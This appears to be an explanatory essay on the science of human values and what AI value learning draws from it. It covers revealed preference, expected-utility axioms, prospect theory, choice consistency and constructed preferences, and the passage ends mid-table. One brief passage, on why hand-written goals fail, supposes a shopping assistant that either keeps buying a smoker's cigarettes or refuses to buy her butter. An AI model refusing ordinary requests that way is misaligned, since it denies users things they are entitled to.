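# Can human values be studied scientifically, and what can AI learn from the results?

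## What does it mean to study human values scientifically?

Studying human values scientifically means trying to find out from evidence what people care about. Economists work mainly from choices, psychologists from questionnaires and experiments, and neuroscientists from recordings of brain activity. Since about 2000, AI researchers have also tried to build systems that infer a person's goals from their behavior. On this scientific approach, a person's values are psychological facts about that person. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, the philosopher de Font-Reaulx (2025) includes attitudes to things the person has never encountered or even thought about, such as not wanting a scorpion in the bedroom.

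A smoker who wants to quit stops on the way home to buy cigarettes. There are at least four ways to say what she values, each based on a different kind of evidence.

Judging by her choice, a smoker who buys cigarettes values them more than the money they cost. Economists call this a revealed preference, meaning a preference they infer from what someone chooses. Choices are appealing evidence largely because they are public and require the chooser to give something up. But they can also mislead. *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) describes a test in which a child gets the treats from whichever tray the child does not point at. Three-year-olds often point at the tray with five treats, even though they understand the rule, and end up with two. An observer who saw only their choices would conclude that small children prefer fewer treats.

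Her words suggest that she values being rid of the habit. Some economists would not accept her words as evidence. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer argued in 2008 that only choices should count in testing an economic theory. The philosophers Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, reply that every science widens its evidence as its instruments improve, and they see no principled reason to exclude verbal reports or brain data. But verbal reports can mislead, because people do not always know what they want. *Literature Review*, Turchin and Denkenberger's survey of what AI safety researchers had written about human values up to early 2019, mentions an experiment in which people explained their preference for faces they had not chosen.

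A third answer comes from her brain. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks neural activity through changes in blood oxygen. The 2024 review *Mapping the Neural Basis of Neuroeconomics with Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging* gathers studies in which activity in reward-related regions rises and falls with subjective value, the worth of an option to the individual. Seeing the packet may well set off such activity in her, but it would be harder to say what the activity meant. Wanting a thing and liking it depend on distinct neural processes, as Sotala notes from work by the neuroscientist Kent Berridge, and an intervention can suppress one without affecting the other. So a strong response to the packet could be craving with little enjoyment.

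Last, there is what she would endorse on reflection. In 1971 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt described an addict who wants a drug and also wants not to want it, and our smoker seems to be in that position. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI safety, proposed a more demanding version, quoted by Turchin and Denkenberger, based on what people would want "in the limit of perfect knowledge", after considering every argument and without unwanted weakness of will. What reflection can correct varies from person to person. Our smoker knows the risks but lacks self-control, while de Font-Reaulx imagines one who smokes only because of a false belief that it does almost no harm. Learning a single fact might be enough to correct that. Researchers cannot observe the end point of such reflection directly, so they have to estimate it from the other kinds of evidence and some view about which corrections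 count as improvements.

The four answers would probably be the same for someone buying bread. They differ when a person is addicted, tempted, uninformed or rushed, and those are also the cases where a helper would most need to know which answer to use.

### From preferences to numbers

A person has a preference when they rank one option above another. When a person's preferences over a set of options are orderly enough, an economist can write them as a utility function, which assigns a number to each option so that preferred options get higher numbers.

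A utility function is ordinal if only the order of its numbers matters. If someone choosing a holiday ranks Cardiff above Bangkok and Bangkok above Amsterdam, the numbers 3, 2 and 1 represent that ranking, and so do 900, 2 and 1. Because the sizes of the numbers are arbitrary, their averages can't be used to compare gambles, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) shows. In its example, one gamble has equal chances of outcomes numbered 2 and 4, and another has equal chances of outcomes numbered 0 and 5. The first has the higher average, 3 against 2.5. Changing the 5 to 10 still represents the same ranking of the four outcomes, but it raises the second gamble's average to 5, above the first's.

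A cardinal utility function also captures how large the differences between options are. Decision theorists measure these differences with lotteries. The idea goes back to Frank Ramsey in 1926, and the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern developed it in 1944. For example, they could offer the traveller a choice between Bangkok for certain and a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, then vary the odds until the traveller has no preference. Suppose this happens when the chance of Cardiff is three in four. If Amsterdam is set at 0 and Cardiff at 1, the lottery is worth ¼ × 0 + ¾ × 1 = 0.75, and so is Bangkok.

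The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary. If Amsterdam had been 1 and Cardiff 5, Bangkok would have been 4, still three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff. Calling Bangkok "75% as good as Cardiff" is meaningless, because on the second scale the figure would be 80%. But on both scales the step from Amsterdam to Bangkok is three times the step from Bangkok to Cardiff, and that ratio is real information about the traveller. Temperature works the same way in Celsius and Fahrenheit.

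All this takes for granted that people weigh a lottery by its expected utility, meaning the utility of each prize multiplied by its probability and then added up. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's achievement was to derive that rule from four conditions, or axioms, on preferences themselves:

- Completeness: of any two options, the person ranks at least one as high as the other.
- Transitivity: if the person ranks B at least as high as A, and C at least as high as B, then the person ranks C at least as high as A.
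- Continuity: if B falls between A and C in the ranking, there is some lottery between A and C that the person finds exactly as good as B for certain.
- Independence: if the person ranks B at least as high as A, the ranking survives when each is mixed, at the same odds, with the same third thing.

Their theorem is that a person's preferences over lotteries satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function for which the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The function is unique apart from its zero point and its unit. The utilities are derived from the preferences, so Cardiff's utility of 1 does not explain why the traveller favours it.

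The usual defence of transitivity is the money pump. Someone who will trade A for B, trade B for C, and then pay a little to swap C for A ends up with A again but less money, and could repeat this until the money ran out. Many people say they would accept no risk of dying for $10, which would violate continuity, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that the same people would cross a road to pick up a $10 bill, despite the small risk of being killed.

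The economist Paul Samuelson defended independence with the example of a coin toss. If two options give the same prize on tails, then tails gives no reason to favour either, and only the prizes for heads should matter. Independence is still the most controversial of the four, and people break it in well-known experiments without seeming foolish.

Completeness is a stronger assumption than it looks. Many thoughtful people have no view on whether it is better for two more people to learn to read or for two more people to live to sixty. An economist who equates preference with choice can set this aside, because a person who has to choose will choose something. But most philosophers and decision theorists take a preference to be a judgement, and on that view these people's preferences are incomplete.

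The theorem has two limits that apply to everything built on it. First, the axioms require only consistency, so a committed smoker and a committed ex-smoker can both satisfy them. Second, utilities can't be compared between people. Two travellers might have identical preferences, including preferences over lotteries, but differ completely in how much they care. Cardiff could be one traveller's dream and only the least bad option for the other. Adding their utilities together requires a further assumption that can't be derived from either traveller's preferences.

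### Rewards, value functions and values

AI research added a second vocabulary that overlaps confusingly with the first. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error, the reward function gives the number the agent receives for each state or action. The value function gives the sum of future rewards the agent can expect from a given state or action onwards. A state with no reward of its own can still have a high value if it leads reliably to rewarded states.

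A smoker's choice shows how reward and value can differ. Suppose a cigarette brings her a reward of 5 now and, on average, later losses that add up to 8. Its value is 5 − 8 = −3, so an agent that acted on the correct value function would not buy it.

De Font-Reaulx gives a contrasting example, in which Miriam gets a flu vaccination. She finds nothing rewarding about being vaccinated; it matters to her because it lowers her chance of flu. If having flu would be 10 units worse for her than avoiding it, and the vaccine cuts her risk from 20% to 5% (the figures are only for illustration), the vaccination is worth 1.5 units to her, all of it from the lower risk of flu. A system that treated her choice as a sign of reward would infer that she likes being vaccinated, and would learn nothing about her attitude to flu. A plain utility function would not help much either. It can record that Miriam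 ranks both being vaccinated and being free of flu highly, but not that she values the vaccination because it helps her avoid flu.

A value function in this technical sense is therefore not the same as a person's values. Sotala and others have proposed that the two are closely connected in the brain, but that is a hypothesis about people and needs evidence.

### Two readings of a utility function

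Suppose that an economist fits a utility function to someone's choices and that it predicts the next hundred of them well. On one reading, the function is a good summary of the person's choices. Milton Friedman and Leonard Savage gave the classic statement of this view in a 1948 paper that tried to explain why the same people buy both insurance and lottery tickets. Their explanation used a utility curve with a bend in it, and they expected readers to object that nobody consults such a curve before placing a bet. *Friedman's Risky Methodology* (Starmer, 2004) quotes their reply at length. They said that people "behave as if they calculated and compared expected utilities", and that the only test was whether the predictions were accurate enough. The stock illustration is an expert billiard player, whose shots an onlooker can predict by assuming that the player solves the equations of motion,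 even though the player doesn't solve them.

The other, mechanistic reading is that something in the head computes the worth of the options and the function describes what it computes. Many neuroscientists write this way. *A neural circuit framework for economic choice* (2026) describes the brain as assigning values to options, which reduces a choice with many dimensions to one. Such a claim can be tested in ways that don't apply to the "as if" reading. For *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices* (2022), researchers passed a weak electric current through the orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the lower front of the brain, in monkeys choosing between juices. The current disrupted the comparison of the two offers without altering the value of either. If utility were only a summary of behaviour, there would be no separate steps of valuing and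 comparing for the current to affect differently. However, a person deciding whether to give up smoking faces a very different choice from a monkey choosing between juices, and the result does not show that one mechanism covers both.

Someone can believe that preferences are real without looking for them in neurons. Dietrich and List hold that preferences are mental states as real as electrons, which physicists also cannot see directly, and they reject attempts to replace talk of minds with talk of brain processes. They also distinguish the evidence for a theory from its subject. Archaeologists dig up pots, for example, but their theories are about the people who used them. Similarly, choices could be evidence for preferences without being all there is to them.

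Turchin and Denkenberger found a similar divide among the 22 AI safety writers they reviewed. Some treat values as patterns in behaviour, and others treat them as hidden facts that can only partly be inferred from behaviour.

Which reading we choose determines what we can discover about the smoker. Gul and Pesendorfer held that two theories with the same implications for choice are the same theory. On this view, "she wants cigarettes" and "she wants to stop and keeps failing" do not differ if they predict the same purchases. Treating them as the same may be adequate for forecasting tobacco sales, but it is no use to someone trying to help her.

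### What people value and what is worth valuing

Even a complete description of what the smoker cares about would not settle whether she ought to care about it. Friedman (1966), in *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, a 1953 essay, took this distinction between descriptive and normative questions from the economist John Neville Keynes, who separated a positive science of "what is" from a normative science of "what ought to be" and said that confusing the two had done a good deal of harm.

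The confusion is easy because "normative" also has a weaker sense. Decision theorists call their axioms normative, meaning that a rational person's preferences ought to satisfy them. They mostly leave aside which preferences are good, and someone whose preferences satisfy every axiom could still have appalling values.

Researchers also confuse the two questions when they treat a norm as evidence about behaviour. In a second paper, in 1952, Friedman and Savage argued that the appeal of the axioms was some reason to think that people obey them. Starmer objects that this argument needs an extra premise, that people rarely act against principles they believe they would not deliberately violate. That premise is a psychological claim and needs its own evidence. The smoker, who sincerely endorses one course and takes another, is at least a reason not to assume it.

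Moral realists believe that normative questions have answers that do not depend on what anyone thinks or wants. This is disputed, but researchers can measure what the smoker wants without settling the dispute.

### Why AI researchers took up the question

A useful AI system needs a goal, and writing that goal by hand has proved inadequate. A shopping assistant told to buy whatever its user usually buys will keep buying cigarettes for a smoker, and one told to protect her health above all else may refuse to buy her butter. Yudkowsky argued that no short description captures what people want from an outcome, and that a small omission can ruin the result, just as one wrong digit in a telephone number connects the caller to a stranger. Sotala adds that a rule that once worked can fail when circumstances change. American law once gave landowners everything above their land to an indefinite height,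 which was harmless until there were aeroplanes. Congress made the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld the decision in 1946. A machine that had learned the old rule without the reasons for it could not have seen that landowners would lose little by the change. The problem is harder for more capable systems, because they can affect more outcomes and have to be right about more of them. Researchers have therefore tried to have machines learn goals from people.

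The work began in computer science and neuroscience at about the same time. In 2000 Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from observed behaviour, and neuroscientists were starting to record single neurons during economic choices. Yudkowsky proposed in 2004 that an AI should act on what humanity would want if it knew more and had thought longer. In 2011 and 2012 Luke Muehlhauser looked to neuroscience for an account of the values such an AI would have to learn. By 2014 "value learning" was an established name for the problem, and over the following years Sotala looked for a similar account in psychology and neuroscience, as did Gopal Sarma and Nick Hay.

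Engineers went ahead without an agreed theory of human values. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained agents on people's judgements of which of two short clips showed better behaviour. In 2022 OpenAI used the same basic method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, to make language models follow instructions, and it released ChatGPT that November. Theorists still disagreed. Turchin and Denkenberger had found that the theories available in 2019 contradicted one another. In 2025 de Font-Reaulx argued that the field's standard representation of human values left out why people hold them, and in 2026 neuroscientists were still working out what different parts of the prefrontal cortex do when a monkey chooses between two drinks.

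## Do people choose as if they had a stable utility function?

A utility function can summarise someone's choices only if those choices do not contradict one another. So economists start by looking for contradictions, using only a record of what the person bought and at what prices.

Suppose apples cost $1 and pears cost $2, and a shopper spends $10 on 2 apples and 4 pears. A week later apples cost $2 and pears cost $1, and the shopper spends $10 on 4 apples and 2 pears. Each week, the other basket would have cost only $8, leaving $2 for more fruit. If more fruit is better than less, each choice implies that the basket bought is better than the other, so no single utility function can explain both choices.

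The generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) rules out such contradictions, including ones that only show up over several purchases. Economists treat basket A as revealed preferred to basket B if the shopper chose A when B cost no more, or if a chain of such choices leads from A to B. GARP requires that A then cost at least as much as B when the shopper chose B. Our shopper violates this because, at the second week's prices, the first basket cost 8 and the second cost 10.

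In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat proved that if a finite record of purchases satisfies GARP, there is a continuous utility function, rising with the amount of every good, that each purchase maximises within its budget. If the record violates GARP, no such function exists. The theorem puts no limit on what the person might be maximising, and a record that satisfies GARP will usually fit many different functions.

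Over a few dozen choices, most people contradict themselves at least once, so a pass-or-fail test is not very informative. Afriat's critical cost efficiency index measures how far every budget has to shrink before the contradictions disappear. At 90%, each of our shopper's budgets is 9, which still covers the rejected basket at 8 with money left over, so the contradiction remains. At 80%, each budget is 8, exactly the price of the rejected basket. Neither choice then shows a strict preference, so the contradiction is gone and the shopper scores 0.8. A perfectly consistent shopper scores 1.

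A score of 0.8 means that, for some well-behaved utility function, nothing costing up to 80% of the shopper's spending was better than what the shopper bought. *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index* (2024) proves that data meeting this condition also fit a second description, in which the shopper could not have done as well for less than 80% of the money. Many papers read 0.8 as "wasted 20% of the money". That looks right for our shopper, since buying each basket in the other week would have cost 16 instead of 20. But *On the Meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index* (Echenique, 2021) gives a different pair of purchases that also scores 0.8, where the same swap would have saved 35%.

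The index is also a poor measure of how unstable someone's tastes are. Echenique imagines two shoppers, Alice and Bob, who each have two conflicting sets of tastes. Alice follows the same tastes in nine periods out of ten and Bob switches every period, yet both score 0.8.

### How consistent people are

In the best-known large study, *Who Is (More) Rational?* (Choi, Kariv and colleagues, 2014), 1,182 Dutch adults each made 25 decisions online. Each time, they divided points between two accounts at a new exchange rate, knowing that only one account, picked at random, would count. Their consistency scores averaged 0.881, compared with 0.954 for Berkeley students and staff in an earlier, similar task with 50 decisions. Dutch households had 15–19% more wealth when the person managing their finances scored one standard deviation higher, after allowing for income, education and other differences.

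These scores are well above chance. In *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025), only 1.5% of simulated people who divided their tokens at random scored above 0.9. The real participants, 1,055 regular customers of a Chinese supermarket chain, averaged 0.941 in the experiment and 0.946 in two years of their meat and vegetable purchases.

But the two scores were uncorrelated, so a person's consistency in the experiment did not predict their consistency in the supermarket. The supermarket figure also makes shoppers look more consistent than they were. Chen and colleagues shuffled each person's choices among that person's budgets and checked how often the shuffled version scored higher. In the experiment, 77% of people scored clearly higher than their own shuffled choices, compared with only 23% in the supermarket.

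The efficiency index is also not very reliable for ranking people. *On the reliability of individual economic rationality measurements* (Nitsch, Lüpken and colleagues, 2022) compared repeated measurements, or two halves of one measurement, in eight datasets with over 1,600 participants. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, the index's reliability ranged from 0.18 to 0.63, and was 0.50 in the Dutch data. Reliability was low mainly because most people get similar, high scores. This makes the link with wealth harder to interpret, although unreliable measurement more often hides a real association than creates a false one.

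A high score does not show that the choices were sensible, either. Someone who puts every point into the left-hand account, whatever the exchange rates, is perfectly consistent and scores 1. But both accounts are equally likely to count, so whenever the right-hand account offers more per point, this person could have had the same chance of a larger payment by putting every point there instead. To test for this, Choi and colleagues added to each person's data a mirror image of their choices, with the accounts swapped. The average score fell from 0.881 to 0.733.

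In *Ever Since Allais*, Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2025) used 50 decisions with three accounts to measure how many people came close to each of three standards, defined as scoring above 0.95. The share was 63% for consistency alone. It fell to 28% when the standard also ruled out choosing a plainly worse gamble, as the left-hand chooser does, and to 16% when it also included von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom. Most rivals to expected utility theory were designed to relax only independence, so if these results are typical, they address the smaller of the two drops.

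### Allais choices and prospect theory

Independence attracted attention because its failures are easy to produce. Maurice Allais described the first in 1953, and the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published a simple version in 1979. They offered people a choice between 3,000 for certain and an 80% chance of 4,000, and 80% took the certain sum. When the choice was between a 25% chance of 3,000 and a 20% chance of 4,000, 65% chose the chance of 4,000.

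The second pair is the first with both probabilities divided by four. Someone who maximises expected utility takes the certain 3,000 only if u(3,000) is greater than 0.8 × u(4,000). Dividing both sides by four shows that 0.25 × u(3,000) is also greater than 0.2 × u(4,000), so this person should prefer the 3,000 option in the second pair too, whatever their utility function.

Kahneman and Tversky's alternative, prospect theory, makes two changes. People judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, usually where they stand now, and they give probabilities a weight that differs from their actual size. In the 1992 version the value of a gain or loss x is

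- v(x) = x^α for gains, and
- v(x) = −λ(−x)^α for losses,

and the weight of a probability p is

- w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ).

The worth of a gamble with one prize is w(p) × v(x). For a gamble with several prizes, each prize's value is still multiplied by a weight and the results are added, but the weights also depend on how the prizes rank.

Tversky and Kahneman estimated α at 0.88, λ at 2.25, and γ at 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. Because α is below 1, each extra pound matters a little less than the one before. People are loss averse, meaning that losses matter more to them than equal gains, when λ is above 1. With these estimates, losing £100 is about as bad as winning £250 is good. The weighting curve raises small probabilities and lowers large ones, so a 1% chance of winning gets a weight of about 5.5% and an 80% chance gets only about 61%.

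That is enough to reproduce the Allais choices. If the value of 3,000 is one unit, 4,000 is worth about 1.29. In the first pair, the certain sum is worth 1 and the gamble about 0.78. In the second, the weights for 25% and 20% are 0.29 and 0.26, so the 3,000 gamble is worth 0.29 and the 4,000 gamble about 0.34, which reverses the preference. The same curves produce the fourfold pattern that *Risk Attitude in the DuLong Minority Ethnicity of China* describes. People seek risk when a gain is unlikely and avoid it when a gain is likely, and for losses they do the reverse. This pattern offers a different answer to Friedman and Savage's puzzle of why people buy both lottery tickets and insurance.

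(Researchers use "subjective value" for several of these quantities. As Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Subjective Values in Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, point out, it can mean the value of a single outcome, of a whole gamble, or the difference between two gambles. This matters when someone reports finding it in the brain.)

The choice patterns have held up well. *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk* (2020) put the original questions to 4,098 people in 19 countries and 13 languages. The results replicated for 94% of the questions and for 12 of the 13 theoretical contrasts, though some effects were smaller than in 1979. This strongly supports the patterns, but it is weaker support for the particular curves, which came later and which other formulas can approximate. A 2024 meta-analysis by Alexander Brown and colleagues covered 607 estimates of the loss-aversion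 coefficient, λ, and put the average just under 2.

Some replications have had less clear results. *Revisiting mental accounting classic paradigms* found that people were more cautious about gains than about losses, as expected, but 56% chose the safe option even when facing losses. Another classic finding, that people will go further to save $5 on a cheap item than on an expensive one, did not clearly replicate.

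Some of the Allais effect could be noise. Suppose a person's true utilities favour the certain sum by 4 units. Dividing the probabilities by four shrinks the gap to 1 unit. If random error of the same size affects both choices, it will reverse the second choice more often. With bell-shaped errors, someone who picks the safer option 80% of the time in the first pair would pick it only about 58% of the time in the second. Researchers usually count that drop as an Allais effect, although this person is an expected-utility maximiser who makes mistakes. Christina McGranaghan and colleagues made this criticism in 2024, and found no systematic effect in new experiments where people stated values instead of choosing.

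Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, reply that stated values have their own biases under noise, and propose a stricter test on choices. The majority has to change sides, so a fall from 80% to 58% would no longer count. Of 143 studies, 78% had shown the effect by the usual standard, but only 41% do by the stricter one, while 7% show the reverse. Kahneman and Tversky's own figures pass the stricter test easily. But in the data from McGranaghan and colleagues, the effect and its reverse each appear at a rate of 10% under that test. Earlier researchers had mostly used sums and odds at which the effect is likely to appear. So the Allais effect seems to be real, but it occurs with some gambles and not in risky choice generally.

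People's choices also depend on how the options are worded. In Tversky and Kahneman's best-known problem, people chose between two programmes to fight a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. When one programme would save 200 for certain and the other had a one-in-three chance of saving everyone, 72% chose the certain programme. When the researchers described that same programme as one in which 400 people would die, only 22% chose it. One proposed explanation is that "200 will be saved" and "400 will die" each leave out what happens to everyone else, and people fill in the gaps differently. But DeKay (2026) reports in *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete* that the effect remains when the descriptions leave nothing out. If the outcomes are identical, a utility function defined on outcomes cannot explain why the choices differ.

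### What machine learning adds

Psychologists used to compare theories on a few dozen gambles at a time, so a theory could look good because of which gambles they had picked. In 2021 Joshua Peterson and colleagues analysed choices on nearly 10,000 pairs of gambles, from a collection with more than 240,000 human judgements. They fitted neural networks to the choices under progressively looser restrictions. At first a network could learn any utility curve but had to combine utilities as expected utility theory requires. Next it could also learn any probability weighting. Finally, it could let the value of a gamble depend on the other gamble in the pair.

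Under the tighter restrictions, the networks learned curves that looked a lot like prospect theory's, even though nobody had built those shapes in. But with enough data, the less restricted networks predicted choices better. A model that switched between two utility curves and two weighting curves, depending on the problem, predicted almost as well as the best network. So a single curve is a good first approximation, but it is incomplete even for simple gambles, because how much people want one gamble depends partly on what else is on offer.

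Centaur, which Marcel Binz and colleagues published in 2025, is much broader. They further trained one of Meta's Llama language models on data from 160 psychology experiments, with more than 60,000 participants and over 10 million choices. In almost every experiment, it predicted the choices of participants whose data was not used in training better than specialised psychological models did. It still did well when the researchers changed the story or structure of a task.

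We can infer very little directly from Centaur about the form of a human utility function. None of its 70 billion parameters is a utility curve that anyone can read off. As with the billiard player, predicting choices doesn't explain them, and Centaur may predict them by means that no person uses. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues found that Centaur could recall strings of up to 256 digits, while people manage about seven.

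Consistency scores cannot show whether a person weighed the options or followed a habit, a problem that predates neural networks. In a second experiment by Chen and colleagues, a quarter of the participants simply chose something near the middle when the two prices were similar. Some utility function will fit that habit, even if they never compared the options.

### Are preferences there before anyone asks?

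Everything so far is compatible with people having settled preferences but expressing them badly. Since the 1970s, some psychologists have argued, more radically, that many preferences do not exist until someone asks about them, and people construct them on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind.

Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic published the central evidence in 1971. In a typical pair of bets from this research, one bet has 35 chances in 36 of winning $4 and otherwise loses $1, while the other has 11 chances in 36 of winning $16 and otherwise loses $1.50. Their average payoffs are almost the same, at $3.86 and $3.85. Many people choose the safer bet, but when asked to name the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, the same people often ask more for the riskier one. Of the 173 students in Lichtenstein and Slovic's first experiment, 127 priced the riskier bet higher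 every time they had chosen the safer one. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out in 1979 to discredit the result, but they reproduced it with real money at stake.

Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation was that people use different procedures to price bets and to choose between them. When asked for a price, they start from the dollar prize and adjust downwards, usually not far enough. When asked to choose, they give more weight to the odds. If this is right, people don't get either answer from a ranking they already had.

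In 2003, Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec had students write down the last two digits of their social security numbers, say whether they would pay that many dollars for various products, and then state the most they would pay. Students whose digits were in the top fifth offered an average of $56 for a cordless keyboard, compared with $16 for those in the bottom fifth. Yet the students' offers were consistent relative to their arbitrary starting points, and nearly all of them offered more for the keyboard than for a trackball. The researchers called this pattern coherent arbitrariness. It complicates revealed preference tests, because someone whose values began as a random number could still pass GARP perfectly. But the size of the effect is in doubt. When Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis repeated the procedure in 2012, they found very weak anchoring for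 ordinary goods and none for lotteries.

People can also fail to notice when they are given something they did not choose. In a 2005 experiment, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographed faces and asked which was more attractive. On some trials the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the face they had rejected, then asked why they had picked it. People detected at most about a quarter of the swaps. The rest of the time they explained a choice they had not made, sometimes by pointing to features that only the rejected face had. The researchers called this choice blindness. In later work, people who had accepted a swap were more likely to choose the face they had originally rejected when they saw the pair again, so believing that they had chosen it seems to have made them like it more. These were quick judgements about strangers with nothing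 at stake. The experiments are good evidence against simply trusting people's explanations of their choices, but much weaker evidence that someone's preference for their own spouse or religion would change as easily.

In 2006, Neil Stewart, Nick Chater and Gordon Brown proposed decision by sampling, a theory of how people might construct preferences. In this theory, a person judges a salary by recalling a few others and counting how many are lower. If two are lower and six are higher, the salary's relative rank is 2 out of 8, or 0.25, and that rank determines how good it feels. The person doesn't need a stored scale of value. The theory can also explain why utility curves fitted to people's choices flatten out, a pattern called diminishing sensitivity. People encounter small sums of money much more often than large ones, so going from £10 to £110 passes many remembered amounts, while going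 from £1,010 to £1,110 passes few. If the theory is right, the fitted curves describe the amounts of money people encounter as much as the people themselves.

### Options that nothing can rank

Perhaps people construct their answers because there is no fact about which option they prefer. Walasek and Brown (2023) argue in *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice* that this is common and affects even ordinary choices, such as picking a flat or a camera.

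Walasek and Brown start from the idea that nothing is better than something else in general, only better in some respect, which they call a covering value. Suppose a university is choosing between two job candidates. The better researcher has an h-index (a measure of how often other researchers cite someone's work) of 62 and a teaching rating of 4 out of 10. The better teacher has an h-index of 40 and a teaching rating of 7. Walasek and Brown think there is no answer to whether the 22-point lead on the h-index is worth more than the 3 points of teaching, because there is no higher scale, such as "academic quality", on which to measure both. They call the two values incommensurable, and the candidates incomparable unless someone specifies which value counts.

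Someone who cannot trade one value off against another can still use rankings. But rankings lead to trouble, as in their example of three flats:

| | Flat 1 | Flat 2 | Flat 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | best | second | worst |
| Rent | worst | best | second |
| Size | second | worst | best |

Flat 1 beats Flat 2 on location and size, Flat 2 beats Flat 3 on location and rent, and Flat 3 beats Flat 1 on rent and size, so the preferences run in a circle. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that group voting has this problem in general. With three or more options, no method of combining voters' rankings always gives a consistent group ranking while also meeting a few modest conditions, such as having no dictator. Walasek and Brown apply the theorem to a single person, treating the covering values as the voters. They also show that removing a flat nobody was going to take can reverse the order of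 the other two. On this account, we should expect many of the inconsistencies that psychologists have catalogued.

One objection is that people do choose, often easily. The psychologist Jonathan Baron gives the example of a pregnant patient with a dangerous brain infection, whose treatment would raise the risk of miscarriage by one in 100,000. Nobody would hesitate to treat her, which suggests that people can weigh the danger of the infection against the risk of miscarriage. Walasek and Brown answer that people can make the same choice without any weighing, by following a simple rule such as ignoring a risk below some threshold. That is possible, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because someone with a threshold for every combination of risks and benefits would be very difficult to tell apart from someone who was trading them off.

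Another objection is that such muddled people should be easy to exploit with the money pump described in the last section, but there is little evidence that this happens. Walasek and Brown argue that in everyday life it is usually obvious which value matters, and that experimenters create confusion by leaving it open. They expect that if people choosing between phones knew that battery life was what counted, the usual effects of adding a third phone would vanish, but they offer this only as a thought experiment. Even if the effects did vanish, that might be weak support for their explanation, since anyone choosing on battery life alone would ignore the other features whether or not they could trade them off.

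Philosophers including Joseph Raz and Ruth Chang have used a better test. Suppose you can't decide between a career in law and one in music, and someone adds £500 a year to the law salary. If the two careers had been exactly tied, the £500 should settle it. For most people it wouldn't, so the careers weren't tied. They may be incomparable, or you may have a preference but only a blurry sense of it. To find out which, an experimenter would need to offer people many similar choices with a range of bonuses. If their preference is blurry, even a small bonus should make them slightly more likely to choose the option that carries it, whereas small bonuses should have no effect if the options are incomparable.

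### How much of this is noise?

Defenders of stable preferences can point out that people are inconsistent even when the question stays the same. *Experience and rationality under risk* repeated choices between options that each person had found almost equally good, and people gave the same answer 70.8% of the time. Reversal rates of up to a third are common in such studies. A stable preference plus a little error would produce this much inconsistency when options are nearly tied, and the reversals showed no clear direction.

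Preferences also look stable when researchers keep the context constant. In *Experimentally Revealed Stochastic Preferences for Multicomponent Choice Options*, participants chose between combinations of milkshakes in a single session under tightly controlled conditions, with a limit on how much they drank. Their preferences stayed stable from one round to the next, and their bids matched their choices, unlike the prices in Lichtenstein and Slovic's experiments. The researchers suggest that the identical conditions may have helped, and milkshakes are also much easier to compare with one another than research is with teaching.

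Preference reversals are the hardest case for this defence. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues, 2026) shows that noise can produce what looks like a reversal. Suppose a woman slightly prefers the safer of two bets. She finds choosing easy and picks that bet 90% of the time, but she finds pricing harder and prices it above the other only 60% of the time. Her preference is the same throughout, even though the 30-point gap looks like a change of mind. If her errors are as likely to go one way as the other, however, a stable preference cannot lead her to favour one bet in most of her choices and the other in most of her prices.

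In most of the experiments that O'Donoghue and colleagues re-examined, people seemed more cautious when choosing than when valuing. But when the researchers worked out which results were possible with stable preferences, they could confidently rule out stable preferences in only 20% of 323 older experiments and 12% of 424 newer ones. These low rates are weaker evidence for stability than they seem, because the test will miss many cases of instability. Each experiment's results are averages over many people with different tastes and different amounts of noise, and even on the strictest assumptions half of all conceivable results are compatible with stability.

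The newer experiments collected choices and valuations from the same people, which allows a much sharper test. If preferences and errors both follow bell curves, a person's stated valuations predict how often they should choose each option. This test rejected stable preferences in about 80% of 84 groups of experiments. The bell-curve assumption could be what is wrong, but the failures followed a pattern. When people compared a guaranteed sum with a gamble, they tended to be more cautious in choosing than in valuing if the gamble had two possible outcomes, and the reverse if it had three. When both options were gambles, there was no consistent difference.

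So noise explains much of the inconsistency, but probably not all of it. The old summary, that people are more cautious when choosing between gambles than when pricing them, holds for only some gambles. Settling the matter will take new experiments in which the same people make the same choices and valuations many times.

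## How are a person's values organised?

The price someone puts on a gamble can change from one question to the next, but their concern for their children's safety is unlikely to. Many psychologists therefore study values across life as a whole rather than in single choices. They ask how much security, success or other people's welfare matters to someone, and which of these concerns tend to go together.

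Early researchers mostly made lists of values. In 1973 the psychologist Milton Rokeach proposed 36, but his list didn't explain why there were 36 or how they were connected. Shalom Schwartz's theory, published in 1992, mainly describes how values are connected. It distinguishes ten values, which it defines as goals that apply across situations, vary in importance and guide a person's life.

| Group | Value | What matters to the person |
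|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | Self-direction | thinking and acting independently |
| | Stimulation | excitement, novelty and challenge |
| On the border | Hedonism | pleasure |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement | success by society's standards |
| | Power | status, and control over people and resources |
| Conservation | Security | safety and stability |
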